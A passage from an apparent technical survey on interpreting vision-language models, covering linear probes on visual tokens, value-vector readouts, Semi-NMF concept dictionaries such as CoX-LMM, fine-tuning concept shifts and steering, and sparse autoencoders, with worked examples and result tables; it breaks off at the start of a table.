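High accuracy on new images shows that the property is readable, while low accuracy shows only that this kind of probe failed to detect it. Accuracy does not show whether words share the concept vector. Shifting every visual token by the same vector changes each score by a constant, which $b_c$ can absorb, so a probe works equally well regardless of the distance between image and word representations. The vector $w_c$ may also differ from the concept vector. If the directions for "red" and "round" overlap, the best direction for detecting red tilts away from "round" so that round objects don't trigger the probe. Adding that direction to a token would therefore do more than add red.

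### Averaged tokens and single tokens

An image produces hundreds of visual tokens, and many studies average them before training a probe. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier at each layer on the average $\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j h_j$ to predict how many dots an image contained, from 12 possible numbers between 1 and 100. The number was linearly readable from early in the vision encoder, although the models' own accuracy across the benchmark ranged from 16% to 84%.

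Averaging the tokens makes the number of dots easier to decode. Since $w^\top \bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w^\top h_j$, the probe adds up evidence from all the patches. If each token encodes only whether its own patch contains a dot, the total grows with the number of dots, and the probe can read a count that no single token contains. The probe may also have measured area, because the dots in its training images were all the same size and the total coloured area grew with their number. The benchmark includes images that hold total area constant, but the probe was not trained on them.

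*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) describes a similar problem for spatial relations. In its photographs of object pairs, one object is always at the centre, so the other object's position alone determines whether "left of" or "right of" is correct. An averaged vector can encode that position without linking each object to its place, so the paper does not treat its probe's success as evidence of such links.

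Training a separate probe for each position avoids the averaging. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, did this at every layer of Molmo, using images of up to 200 simple shapes. Probes at virtually every position predicted the number of shapes well, with little change across layers. Yet when they deleted half of the visual tokens at random, Molmo's counting accuracy halved, and with three quarters deleted it was close to zero. They suggest that every token contains the count but the model attends only to some of them. The model may instead tally objects across patches without reading the total from any token, in which case deleting patches would remove objects from the tally.

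### What text positions can retrieve

Most probes read the residual stream of visual tokens, which text positions never receive directly. In each attention head, a visual token $h$ (after normalisation) produces a key $W_K h$ and a value $W_V h$. A text position uses the keys to weight the tokens, then receives the weighted sum of their values. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the values because anything that passes from image to text must go through them.

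They studied LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B on six tasks. Only one task involved training: a linear classifier learned to separate foreground from background from five labelled examples. In the others, they clustered the values, matched each patch to its nearest neighbour in another image or video frame, or selected the patches whose values had the largest inner product with the vector for a class name or description. These tests are closer to lenses than to trained probes. The results for LLaVA-OneVision, with higher scores better, were:

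| Task | Connector output | Best values | Original encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Object common to several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching object parts | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Tracking through video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The last column shows results for SigLIP before its multimodal training in LLaVA-OneVision. It scores higher than the connector output on every task and higher than the best values on three tasks. Multimodal training therefore seems to make the encoder lose some spatial detail, which the language model only partly restores.

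The middle column's scores may be inflated because it reports the best of 112 sets of values for each task (four from each of the model's 28 layers), while the connector output has only one set. This selection could explain a lead of two or three points, but probably not the nine-point lead on matching parts.

On average, segmentation (marking out objects) peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Matching improved sharply in layers 7 to 10 and then declined. Text placed before the image also affected the values. Naming the correct setting in that text raised the segmentation score for night-time motorway scenes from 63.4 to 68.2, while naming the wrong one lowered it to 62.1.

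In some attention heads, the image keys barely varied from one image to the next. When Liu, Kamath and colleagues blocked text from attending to those keys in the last ten layers, the score on POPE, which tests whether models report absent objects, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in the first eight layers lowered the score to 65.1.

### Readable but missing from the answer

For three tasks, answers derived from the values were compared with the model's own answers to the same questions. The values gave the right answer and the model a wrong one on 7.5% of questions about matching parts, 18.5% about visual similarity and 33.3% about art style. The model was right and the values wrong on 2.5%, 6.7% and 6.0%, respectively.

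The art-style figure is less striking than it looks because the question has only two options and the model was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. The values were right on 81.1% of the questions, so a model that ignored the image and guessed would have produced a gap of about 41%. On matching parts, the values were right only slightly more often than the model (41% versus 36%).

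Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found much larger gaps. They tested existing models that each combine one of four vision encoders with Vicuna. The developers of these models had trained only the connector, so the encoder inside each one was identical to the original. For most tasks, their direct readout compared encoder vectors by cosine similarity and chose the closest option. They also gave the model a blank image to see what it would answer without any visual evidence. With the encoder DINOv2, the accuracies were:

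| Task | Direct readout | Model's answer | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
| Corresponding object parts | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Parts with the same function | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Which object is nearer | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Matching art style | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
| Odd object out | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

On most tasks the model did little better with the image than without it. The same readout generally still worked on visual tokens throughout the layers of the connector and the language model, with some sharp drops at the last layer, so neither component had destroyed the information. Learning a few extra prompt vectors helped only slightly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model on 5,000 examples per task helped more than tuning the same number of parameters in the encoder or connector.

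However, the readout skips part of the task that the model must do itself. To match a point between two photographs, the researchers compare the vectors at the marked points. The model has to find the markers, work out which letter belongs to which point, and discover that it should compare the patches. The gap between the readout and the model therefore reflects both information the model doesn't use and a procedure it lacks. The fine-tuning result fits this explanation, since a language model can learn a procedure from a few thousand examples only if the visual tokens already contain the information it needs.

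### Where position, attributes, relations and number become readable

**Position.** Two 2026 papers trained linear probes to predict where in the grid each visual token came from. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, position was readable in the encoder's early layers, had largely vanished by its last ones, and then rose again inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, 13 in LLaVA-13B and 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* puts the peaks at layer 14 for LLaVA-7B, 12 for LLaVA-13B and 10 for Qwen-7B, so the exact peak is uncertain by a layer or two. Some of the recovery may have little to do with the picture, because a language model also encodes each token's place in the sequence.

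**Attributes.** Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked for colour, material and shape in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their method, VELens, is halfway between a lens and a probe. It applies LogitLens to each visual token in the object's region and computes the share of competing words, such as other colours, that rank below the correct one. A logistic regression then combines the scores, one per layer. In Qwen, evidence of material was already strong in early layers, while evidence of colour rose sharply near the final layer. LogitLens tends to work better in late layers, which may partly explain the rise for colour.

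**Relations.** Probes in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found information about which object comes first in background tokens as well as in the objects' own tokens. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examined questions that models got wrong once a third spatial option was added to the prompt. A linear probe on the last position, trained on correctly answered questions about other scenes, recovered the true relation with 0.998 accuracy across seven models, and exceeded 0.92 at the first layer. However, this probe read a word token that had gathered information from the image, not a visual token.

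**Number.** *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) probed the final text token in four models for counts from 1 to 9. Probes for the true count stopped improving at earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, which performed best near the final layer. *Counting Circuits* (2026) suggests that the count moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token. Swapping in internal vectors from an image with a different number of dots had the most effect at the image tokens before layer 15, and at the last prompt token from that layer on.

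### How many errors have the evidence in place?

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a model makes an error even though it has encoded the evidence. Using VELens with an attention-based probe to detect the object, they detected both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since the probe makes mistakes, they also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, and suppose that when evidence is absent, the probe correctly finds nothing at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time. Then the probe must find nothing in at least $\beta(1-\mu)$ of all errors, so

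$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{\beta}.$$

To estimate $\beta$, they added noise to the object and recorded how often the probe found nothing. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Both bounds depend on the assumption that the probe behaves no worse on genuinely missing evidence than on noisy images.

This assumption can fail. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) shows that linear probes can read an object's usual colour from greyscale photographs. A probe could therefore report "yellow" by recognising a banana, even if the model never encoded the banana's colour. Noise would not expose this shortcut, because it hides the banana as well as its colour. However, a model probably errs most often on objects with unusual colours, for which the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

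In a further experiment that supports the diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues strengthened the text's attention to the object's region at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found apparent evidence and 12% of the others.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe sees labelled examples, and with enough parameters it can learn to compute a property that the model never represents as such. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the probe on those labels too. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, defines it,

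$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For images, one could label all dogs "blue" and all cars "green", whatever their actual colour. If a probe scores almost as well on these labels as on real colours, it may be recognising objects and memorising a label for each. Shuffling labels separately for every image is a weaker check, because the training labels then don't help predict the test labels, and even a very flexible probe should score at chance.

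The other remedy is to limit the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when predicting parts of speech. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels don't ensure that the probe learns the control task without help from the representation, since a representation that clearly identifies each word makes any labelling of words easy to learn. In that paper, one probe scored 74.48% on the control task, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

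Studies of visual tokens mostly use simple probes. The position studies and *NumerosityVLM* use linear ones, and VELens learns only one weight per layer. El-Shangiti and colleagues compared four designs and found that logistic regression performed almost as well as a network with 512 hidden units, which suggests that the larger probe was not computing the count itself. The probes in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* are the most open to the objection that a probe may compute the answer itself, because each has two hidden layers and the main text reports no control task. This objection hardly applies to the cosine comparisons in *Hidden in plain sight*, which involve no training, but it does apply to that paper's depth test, for which the researchers trained a separate prediction network.

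None of these remedies shows that the model uses what the probe finds. El-Shangiti and colleagues went further and pushed the final text token from the probe's direction for the model's answer towards its direction for the true count. Accuracy rose over a broad range of strengths, while pushing in random directions lowered it, so the probe's direction can affect the answer. But the researchers had to supply the true count to choose that direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

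A probe has a known target and a measurable error. A learned dictionary has neither until someone interprets its elements, so probes are also a useful baseline for evaluating dictionaries on the same labels. But a probe can only find properties that someone thought to label. A probe for colour cannot reveal that a model also distinguishes wet fur from dry, though a dictionary learned without labels might.

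## Decomposing the tokens for one word into a small dictionary

Researchers can learn a dictionary without labels, but they still have to choose which vectors to decompose and how many concepts to extract. Parekh and colleagues decomposed the vectors for one word at a time into just 20 concepts. They describe their method, CoX-LMM, as the first of its kind for multimodal models of this size. Most of their experiments use text positions where the model is about to write the word. Their only experiment on visual tokens, a small one in an appendix, bears most directly on whether images and words share concepts.

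### From one word to 20 concepts

For the word "dog", Parekh and colleagues started with about 120,000 training images from COCO, a captioning dataset, and kept the 3,693 for which both DePALM's caption and a human caption contained "dog". For each image, they found the first position at which DePALM predicted "dog" and stored the residual stream there at layer 31, which they describe as the final layer before the unembedding matrix.

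The model predicts "dog" from the position just before it, so if the caption reads "a black dog", the stored vector is the one at "black". That vector combines information that attention has gathered from the visual tokens with information from the text already written, so a "black" concept found there may come partly from the word "black". The model presumably wrote that word because of the image, but the visual tokens may not contain the same concept vector.

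The stored vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$ with 4,096 rows and 3,693 columns, which the method approximates as a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$Z \approx UV, \qquad z_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{20} V_{kj}\,u_k.$$

The columns $u_k$ of $U$ are the concept vectors, and $V$ holds their activations for each image. The constraints on $U$ and $V$ largely determine what kind of concept comes out:

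| Method | Concept vectors | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular, length 1 | Any sign |
| K-means | Unrestricted | 1 for a single concept, 0 for the rest |
| NMF | No negative entries | Not negative |
| Semi-NMF | Any sign, length at most 1 | Not negative, with a penalty on their sum |

PCA can describe a white dog as a negative amount of "black dog", which is hard to interpret. K-means assigns each token to one cluster, so it can represent a dog that is both black and running only if some cluster happens to contain black running dogs. NMF avoids both problems and has a reputation for interpretable concepts, but it can't reproduce a $Z$ with negative entries. Parekh and colleagues therefore chose Semi-NMF, which restricts only the activations. It solves

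$$\min_{U,V}\; \lVert Z - UV\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert V\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to } V \ge 0,\; \lVert u_k\rVert_2 \le 1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second, a penalty, is the sum of the activations, and it pushes small ones to zero. Without the limit on the concept vectors' length, one could double every vector and halve every activation, which would leave the approximation unchanged but halve the penalty.

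To see what the penalty does, take two perpendicular concept vectors of length 1 and a token whose inner products with them are $z = (3, 0.4)$. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each concept, which is to minimise $(z_k - v_k)^2 + \lambda v_k$ over $v_k \ge 0$. The solution is

$$v_k = \max(0,\; z_k - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the activations are $(2.5, 0)$. PCA with the same two vectors would give $(3, 0.4)$. Semi-NMF drops the weak concept but also understates the strong one by 0.5. Learned concept vectors usually aren't perpendicular, so in practice an algorithm has to solve for all 20 activations together.

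Parekh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. A threshold of 0.5 substantially reduces a token's inner products if they are around 1 but barely changes them if they are around 100. The same setting can therefore produce sparse activations in one model or layer and dense ones in another.

In the last step, which they call multimodal grounding, they use images and words to give each concept vector a meaning. For images, they take the five with the highest activations. For words, they apply LogitLens to the concept vector $u_k$ instead of a token, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and taking the 15 items with the highest scores. They then discard stop words such as "the" and anything that isn't an English word of at least three letters.

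The concepts for "dog" included hot dogs, black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, running or playing, groups of animals, and a dog together with a cat. For one test photograph, the three most active concepts were long hair, small or puppy-like dogs, and black-and-white colouring.

### Do the words fit the images?

To score a dictionary, Parekh and colleagues found the most active concept for each test image and measured how well that concept's words fitted the image. Their main measure was CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity between a separate CLIP model's embeddings of an image and a text. The text was a comma-separated list of up to ten of the concept's words.

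They also measured whether different concepts had different words. If $T_k$ is the set of words for concept $k$, the overlap of a dictionary with $K$ concepts is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \ne k} \frac{\lvert T_l \cap T_k\rvert}{\lvert T_k\rvert},$$

the average share of one concept's words that another concept also has.

For comparison, they replaced the words with random ones, and in a separate test learned the dictionary from images of pure noise. A baseline that they call Simple uses the longest vectors in $Z$ as its concepts and assigns each test token to the closest. The results for DePALM were:

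| Method | "Dog": CLIPScore | "Dog": overlap | "Cat": CLIPScore | "Cat": overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | – | 0.539 | – |
| Noise images | 0.425 | – | 0.461 | – |
| Simple | 0.546 | 0.371 | 0.589 | 0.452 |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.004 | 0.541 | 0.000 |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.501 | 0.608 | 0.500 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.086 | 0.627 | 0.146 |
| Human captions | 0.783 | – | 0.798 | – |

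For both words, Semi-NMF scores about a third of the way from random words to human captions. A gap is expected, since a list of words could hardly match a caption written for that particular image.

However, random words are easy to beat because the lists come from decoding randomly chosen token vectors. Almost any list containing "dog" or "puppy" should fit a picture of a dog better. A test of whether the word "black" belongs to the concept for black dogs would be to swap the word lists among the 20 "dog" concepts and measure how far the score falls, but none of the baselines does this.

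K-means and the Simple baseline often score as well as Semi-NMF on CLIPScore. Across the eight words that Parekh and colleagues tested in detail, Semi-NMF scored significantly higher than K-means only for "cat" and significantly lower for "cake". It scored significantly higher than Simple for "dog" and "cat" and significantly lower for "bus". For another 30 nouns, the average scores were 0.637 for K-means, 0.631 for Semi-NMF and 0.626 for Simple. A second measure, which compares sentences built from the concept's words with human captions, gave similarly mixed results.

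Semi-NMF's advantage over these two methods is its lower overlap, which was 0.156 on the 30 nouns, compared with 0.452 for K-means and 0.443 for Simple. Low overlap is not enough on its own, since PCA has almost none but its words fit the images poorly. Parekh and colleagues prefer Semi-NMF because it does reasonably well on both measures.

Some of the difference in overlap may come from the average of all the "dog" vectors, $\mu$, which the K-means concepts still contain when they are decoded. A K-means concept is the average of a cluster, so it equals $\mu + d_k$, where $d_k$ is the cluster's difference from $\mu$. Decoding it gives $W_U\mu + W_U d_k$. The first term is the same for every cluster and presumably favours words such as "dog" and "puppy". PCA normally subtracts $\mu$ first, which would help explain its tiny overlap. Subtracting $\mu$ from the K-means concepts before decoding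 them might remove much of their overlap too.

PCA may also be better than its CLIPScores suggest. The sign of each concept vector is arbitrary, because $u_k$ and $-u_k$ describe the data equally well. If a component separates white dogs from black ones, an image of a white dog can activate it strongly and still be assigned the word "black".

### How much of the token do 20 concepts describe?

Parekh and colleagues chose 20 concepts because that was generally the smallest number that cut the squared error by at least half compared with no dictionary. Up to half of the vectors' squared length therefore remains unexplained. The explained half also includes the average vector $\mu$, which doesn't distinguish one dog from another. If $\mu$ made up 40% of the squared length and the dictionary reproduced it perfectly, the concepts would have to explain only a sixth of the variation between images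 (10 of the remaining 60 percentage points). The number 20 is convenient rather than natural, since CLIPScore stayed about the same with 30 or 50 concepts and overlap tended to fall.

The hand-labelled check on four "dog" vectors showed that the labels are also imperfect. The bulldog vector's label was right only half the time, and a careful reader could have spotted the problem because the vector's top five images included toy dogs. The vector for brown dogs also responded to some dark-coloured dogs, but neither its images nor its words showed this. Parekh and colleagues suggest that common or distinctive properties get their own vectors, while rarer ones are combined in shared vectors. The check covers only images that activate a vector strongly, so it doesn't measure how many black dogs the "black dog" vector misses.

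DePALM's encoder and the CLIPScore metric both use CLIP, which could make the evaluation circular. Parekh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two other encoders, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to fill in hidden parts of images. The scores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602 with these encoders and 0.610 with CLIP. For "cat", they were 0.628, 0.629 and 0.627, in the same order. The results don't depend on having CLIP inside the model. Many of the concepts were also similar, and the researchers take both findings as a sign that the language model's own processing plays a major role. That is plausible, but the stored vectors come from positions where each model is about to write "dog", and a model that captions images competently would need similar information there whatever its encoder.

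The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model was trained on images. For "cat", Semi-NMF and Simple had almost the same CLIPScore (0.621 and 0.625), but Semi-NMF's overlap was much lower (0.166 versus 0.479).

How well a concept's words match its images depends heavily on the layer. For "dog" and "cat" in DePALM, the words of a concept matched its top images no better than random words did in the early layers, and the match improved noticeably only around layers 20 to 25. However, the top images of different concepts were well separated even in early layers. The early concept vectors may therefore group dog images sensibly, even though the unembedding matrix doesn't map those vectors to fitting words. This would fit the poor results of LogitLens in the early layers of many models.

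In the last layer, by contrast, the decoded words have a fairly direct interpretation. Ignoring the final normalisation, the scores for the next word are

$$W_U z \approx \sum_k v_k\, W_U u_k,$$

so each concept contributes its own scores to the choice of word. After "a", a model describing a black dog might plausibly continue with "dog", "black" or "large". A concept that decodes to "black" and "large" may therefore reflect other words that the model could have written at that point. This is useful information about the prediction, but weak evidence that the model represented "black" as a separate concept in earlier layers.

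### Visual tokens that decode to "dog"

For the experiment on visual tokens, Parekh and colleagues kept the same word, layer, number of concepts and starting images, but chose the vectors differently. They went through DePALM's ten visual tokens in order, multiplied each one's final-layer vector by the unembedding matrix and took the first vector whose highest-scoring word was "dog". If no token qualified, they dropped the image. This left 1,752 vectors, compared with 3,693 from text positions.

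They illustrate 12 of the resulting 20 concepts and list six that, judged by eye, resemble concepts from the text positions in both their top images and their words. They suggest that these concepts may emerge while the language model processes the visual tokens, and that the information then passes to the text positions.

The concepts can't have leaked in from the caption, because of the causal mask. In 47% of the images, at least one of ten visual tokens had "dog" as its top word out of the whole vocabulary, which is notable because training never requires a visual token to predict a word. But this finding comes from LogitLens alone, before any decomposition.

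What the dictionary adds is harder to judge because of how they selected the tokens. If $w_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for vocabulary item $t$, and $\tilde h$ is the normalised final vector, a visual token enters the dataset only if

$$w_{\text{dog}}^\top \tilde h > w_t^\top \tilde h \quad \text{for every } t \neq \text{dog}.$$

Every vector in the dataset therefore points towards "dog" more than towards any other word. The concept vectors have to reproduce these vectors as sums with positive weights, so at least some of them are likely to decode to "dog" or related words. Parekh and colleagues also collected the text vectors where the model predicted "dog", so the two dictionaries would probably share some words even if visual tokens and word tokens had little in common elsewhere. The selection also discards more than half of the images and all but one of the ten tokens in each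 remaining image. The discarded tokens are the ones most likely to look different from words.

The filter does not require a token to encode finer properties such as black fur or running, so the selection would not explain a visual concept whose images show black dogs and whose words include "black". Such a match would be a real finding, but it would not show that images and words use the same vector.

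One reason is that the visual and text dictionaries describe many of the same photographs. Any two reasonable representations of these photographs would probably separate hot dogs from dogs, and black dogs from brown ones, so similar groups of images are not evidence that the two dictionaries have similar directions.

Similar words are better evidence, but two concepts can have similar words and still point in nearly orthogonal directions. Suppose a visual concept and a text concept each have a cosine of 0.2 with the row for "black", which could be enough to put "black" near the top of both lists. If the rest of each vector points in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the two concepts is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

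The proposed route from visual tokens to words also remains untested. The vectors come from the end of the language model, with at most one layer left in which they could affect the output. If visual tokens pass a concept on to words, they must do so mostly in earlier layers, but the decoded words fit the images only from about layer 20. The connector may also have already supplied the concept, an objection that Fan and colleagues raised against LogitLens. The model wrote "dog" for all 3,693 images, including the 1,941 in which no visual token had "dog" as its top word. The word can evidently appear in a caption without any visual token decoding to it.

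### Comparing dictionaries before and after fine-tuning

The same group later developed a numerical way to compare two dictionaries, though not for images and words. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) studied how the concepts for a word change when a model is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned LLaVA on three sets of Visual Genome captions: about 21,000 that mention colours, 27,000 places and 5,000 sentiments. They extracted 20 concepts per word before and after fine-tuning, again from positions where the model predicts the word. This time they used K-means, because it is simple and its concepts are easy to add and subtract.

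They matched each original concept to the fine-tuned concept with the highest cosine similarity and counted the decoded words the two shared. Some concepts changed only slightly. For example, a concept for "bus" might gain a few words about streets or stations after training on places. Others disappeared or turned into something unrelated. Before displaying the concepts for "bus", they had to filter out words such as "bus" and "vehicle" that recurred across many clusters. The K-means clusters in the earlier paper overlapped in the same way.

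Matching each concept to its nearest concept allows several to share one partner. The supplement to *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* describes a stricter version that pairs every concept with exactly one other, choosing the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose concept A has cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 with concepts 1 and 2, while concept B has 0.75 and 0.2. Nearest matching pairs both A and B with concept 1. The one-to-one method pairs A with 2 and B with 1, since $0.7 + 0.75$ is more than $0.8 + 0.2$.

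Khayatan and colleagues also tried to predict the fine-tuned concepts from the original ones. Let $a_m$ and $b_m$ be the vectors for image $m$ before and after fine-tuning, and let $A_k$ be the images for which concept $k$ is the most active. They add the average change over those images to the original concept:

$$u_k^{\text{shifted}} = u_k + \frac{1}{\lvert A_k\rvert}\sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m).$$

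For most of the words tested, the shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned concepts than the original concepts did. The paper concludes that simple addition can recover fine-tuned concepts from the original model. But a K-means concept $u_k$ is the average of $a_m$ over $A_k$, so adding the shift cancels the $a_m$ terms and leaves the average of the fine-tuned vectors for the same images. This average will match a fine-tuned concept whenever fine-tuning leaves the grouping of images mostly intact. The result is therefore evidence that the groups are fairly stable, and much weaker evidence that the original model already contained the new concepts.

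Khayatan and colleagues later used such differences for steering, which CoX-LMM had not attempted. Adding a vector that leads from "yes" answers to "no" answers at LLaVA's last layer changed 828 answers from "yes" to "no" and lowered accuracy on other types of questions by about two points or less. But adding a vector $s$ at the last layer adds roughly $W_U s$ to the word scores, so the result is little evidence of how the model reaches its answer.

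The captioning experiments are more informative. Steering captions worked best at layer 20, which leaves the later layers to process the change. In a test of replacing gendered nouns with neutral ones, vectors between matched K-means concepts changed 632 of 794 captions from LLaVA, compared with 232 for a single vector between the overall averages. The matched vectors also did better in Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL. So concepts extracted this way can affect what a model writes. But they came from text positions, and the comparison doesn't include random vectors of the same length.

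### What a stronger test would need

Apparently no one has published a repeat of the visual-token experiment. ML Anthology, a bibliographic site, lists another paper by Khayatan on steering, but none of the titles it lists for Khayatan suggests a return to visual tokens. A better version of the experiment would take fairly little computing time, since extracting and analysing one dictionary for DePALM takes 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

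A follow-up test would cover several words. "Dog" is a common word with a convenient second meaning, and the hot-dog concept is easy to find because photographs of hot dogs look so different from photographs of dogs. Parekh and colleagues already have text dictionaries for 38 nouns, so building visual dictionaries for the same nouns would show whether six matches out of 20 is typical.

The choice of visual tokens should not depend on what they decode to. In DePALM one could use all ten tokens, or pick one at random from each image. LLaVA-1.5 would be a better model because one can select patches inside a region labelled as a dog. The dictionary would then include patches that decode to fragments of words or to nothing sensible. One should also subtract the average visual token from the visual tokens, and the average word token from the word tokens, before decomposing each set. Otherwise some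 of the 20 concepts will describe only the distance between the two groups.

The matching score could be the one-to-one cosine from the fine-tuning study. It compares the vectors directly, so it would also work in the earlier layers, where the unembedding matrix gives poor descriptions. It would also help to check whether matched concepts are active for the same images. If a visual concept and a text concept both represent black dogs, their activations should rise and fall together across photographs. This check alone wouldn't show that the concepts share a direction, but it would show whether a pair with a high cosine has the same meaning.

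Any such score needs a chance level, because an algorithm that searches for the best pairs will always find some. Matching the visual concepts for "dog" with the text concepts for "bus" would give one estimate. The score also needs a ceiling, which one could get by splitting the text vectors for "dog" in half, learning a dictionary from each half, and matching the two dictionaries. An average cosine of 0.3 between the visual and text concepts for "dog" would mean little if the mismatched "dog" and "bus" concepts reached 0.28, but it would be impressive if they reached only 0.05 and the two text halves reached no more than 0.4.

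Some recent work uses other methods and doesn't select tokens by word. *Through the LENS* (2026) decomposes vectors from images and text together, and labels each neighbourhood of the space using the image patches and text passages in it. In several settings, the resulting coefficients matched photographs with pictures of printed class names and with class labels in text better than the raw vectors did. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to sort concepts into visual, textual and multimodal ones. The autoencoders learn a much larger dictionary that isn't tied to a single word.

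## Sparse autoencoders trained on multimodal models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) typically learns tens of thousands of concept vectors, compared with 20 in CoX-LMM. Researchers first used SAEs on text-only language models, and several groups have since trained them on multimodal ones. Many of the resulting concept vectors activate on recognisable things in images. Several of these SAEs use activations from the vision encoder, so there is less evidence about visual tokens inside the language model.

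### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a token vector $h$ into a long list of activations $c$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the token from them:

$$c = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_k c_k u_k.$$

The concept vectors $u_k$ are the columns of the decoder's matrix, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ helps to make the activations sparse. In the simplest version it is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

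$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k c_k.$$

The second term is an L1 penalty like the one in Semi-NMF, and it has the same drawback of understating strong concepts. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. A patch of blank sky therefore gets as many concepts as a patch of crowded street. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more concepts than others.

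Unlike Semi-NMF, an SAE computes a new token's activations in one step, which makes it practical to process hundreds of millions of tokens.

For a small example, take a residual stream with three dimensions, $k = 2$ and a dictionary of four concept vectors:

$$u_{\text{dog}} = (1, 0, 0), \quad u_{\text{grass}} = (0, 1, 0), \quad u_{\text{red}} = (0, 0, 1), \quad u_{\text{collar}} = (0.6, 0, 0.8).$$

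Suppose the token for a patch showing a dog on grass is $h = (3, 1.7, 0.2)$. If the encoder takes inner products with the concept vectors and all offsets are zero, the values before TopK are 3 for "dog", 1.7 for "grass", 0.2 for "red" and 1.96 for "collar". TopK keeps "dog" and "collar", although this dog has no collar. "Collar" scores highly only because its vector overlaps with the one for "dog". The reconstruction is $(4.18, 0, 1.57)$, and its squared error of 6.14 is more than half the token's squared length of 11.93.

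Training can reduce this error because the encoder has its own weights and offsets. With an offset of −2, the "collar" activation falls to zero, so TopK keeps "dog" and "grass", and the reconstruction $(3, 1.7, 0)$ has a squared error of only 0.04. A token that does contain a collar, such as $3u_{\text{dog}} + 2u_{\text{collar}}$, still gives "collar" an activation of 1.8, close to the correct value of 2.

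A dictionary with more elements can give dog breeds their own vectors, but it may also contain more dead elements, which never activate on any token. An element that never reaches the top $k$ gets no signal from the reconstruction error and tends to stay dead, so some SAEs are trained with an extra loss term to prevent this.

The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

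where $\bar h$ is the average token. Subtracting the average avoids the problem with Semi-NMF's error, which gives credit for reproducing what all the tokens have in common. But a low FVU doesn't guarantee that the dictionary captures everything of interest. In the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, reached an FVU of 0.0046 with only six active elements per token. Six nameable properties can hardly exhaust what a patch contains. More likely, a few dominant directions account for most of the variance in that layer, and the remaining half a percent could still include details that the model uses.

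### In the encoder or in the language model

An SAE in the vision encoder describes vectors from before the connector, so it can't show what the language model's layers do with them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) and *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs in CLIP, the encoder in many LLaVA models. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained one inside a language model. Zhao and colleagues worked with SAEs in both a vision encoder and a language model, but the two came from different models.

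| Study | Position of the SAE | Elements | Sparsity | Training data |
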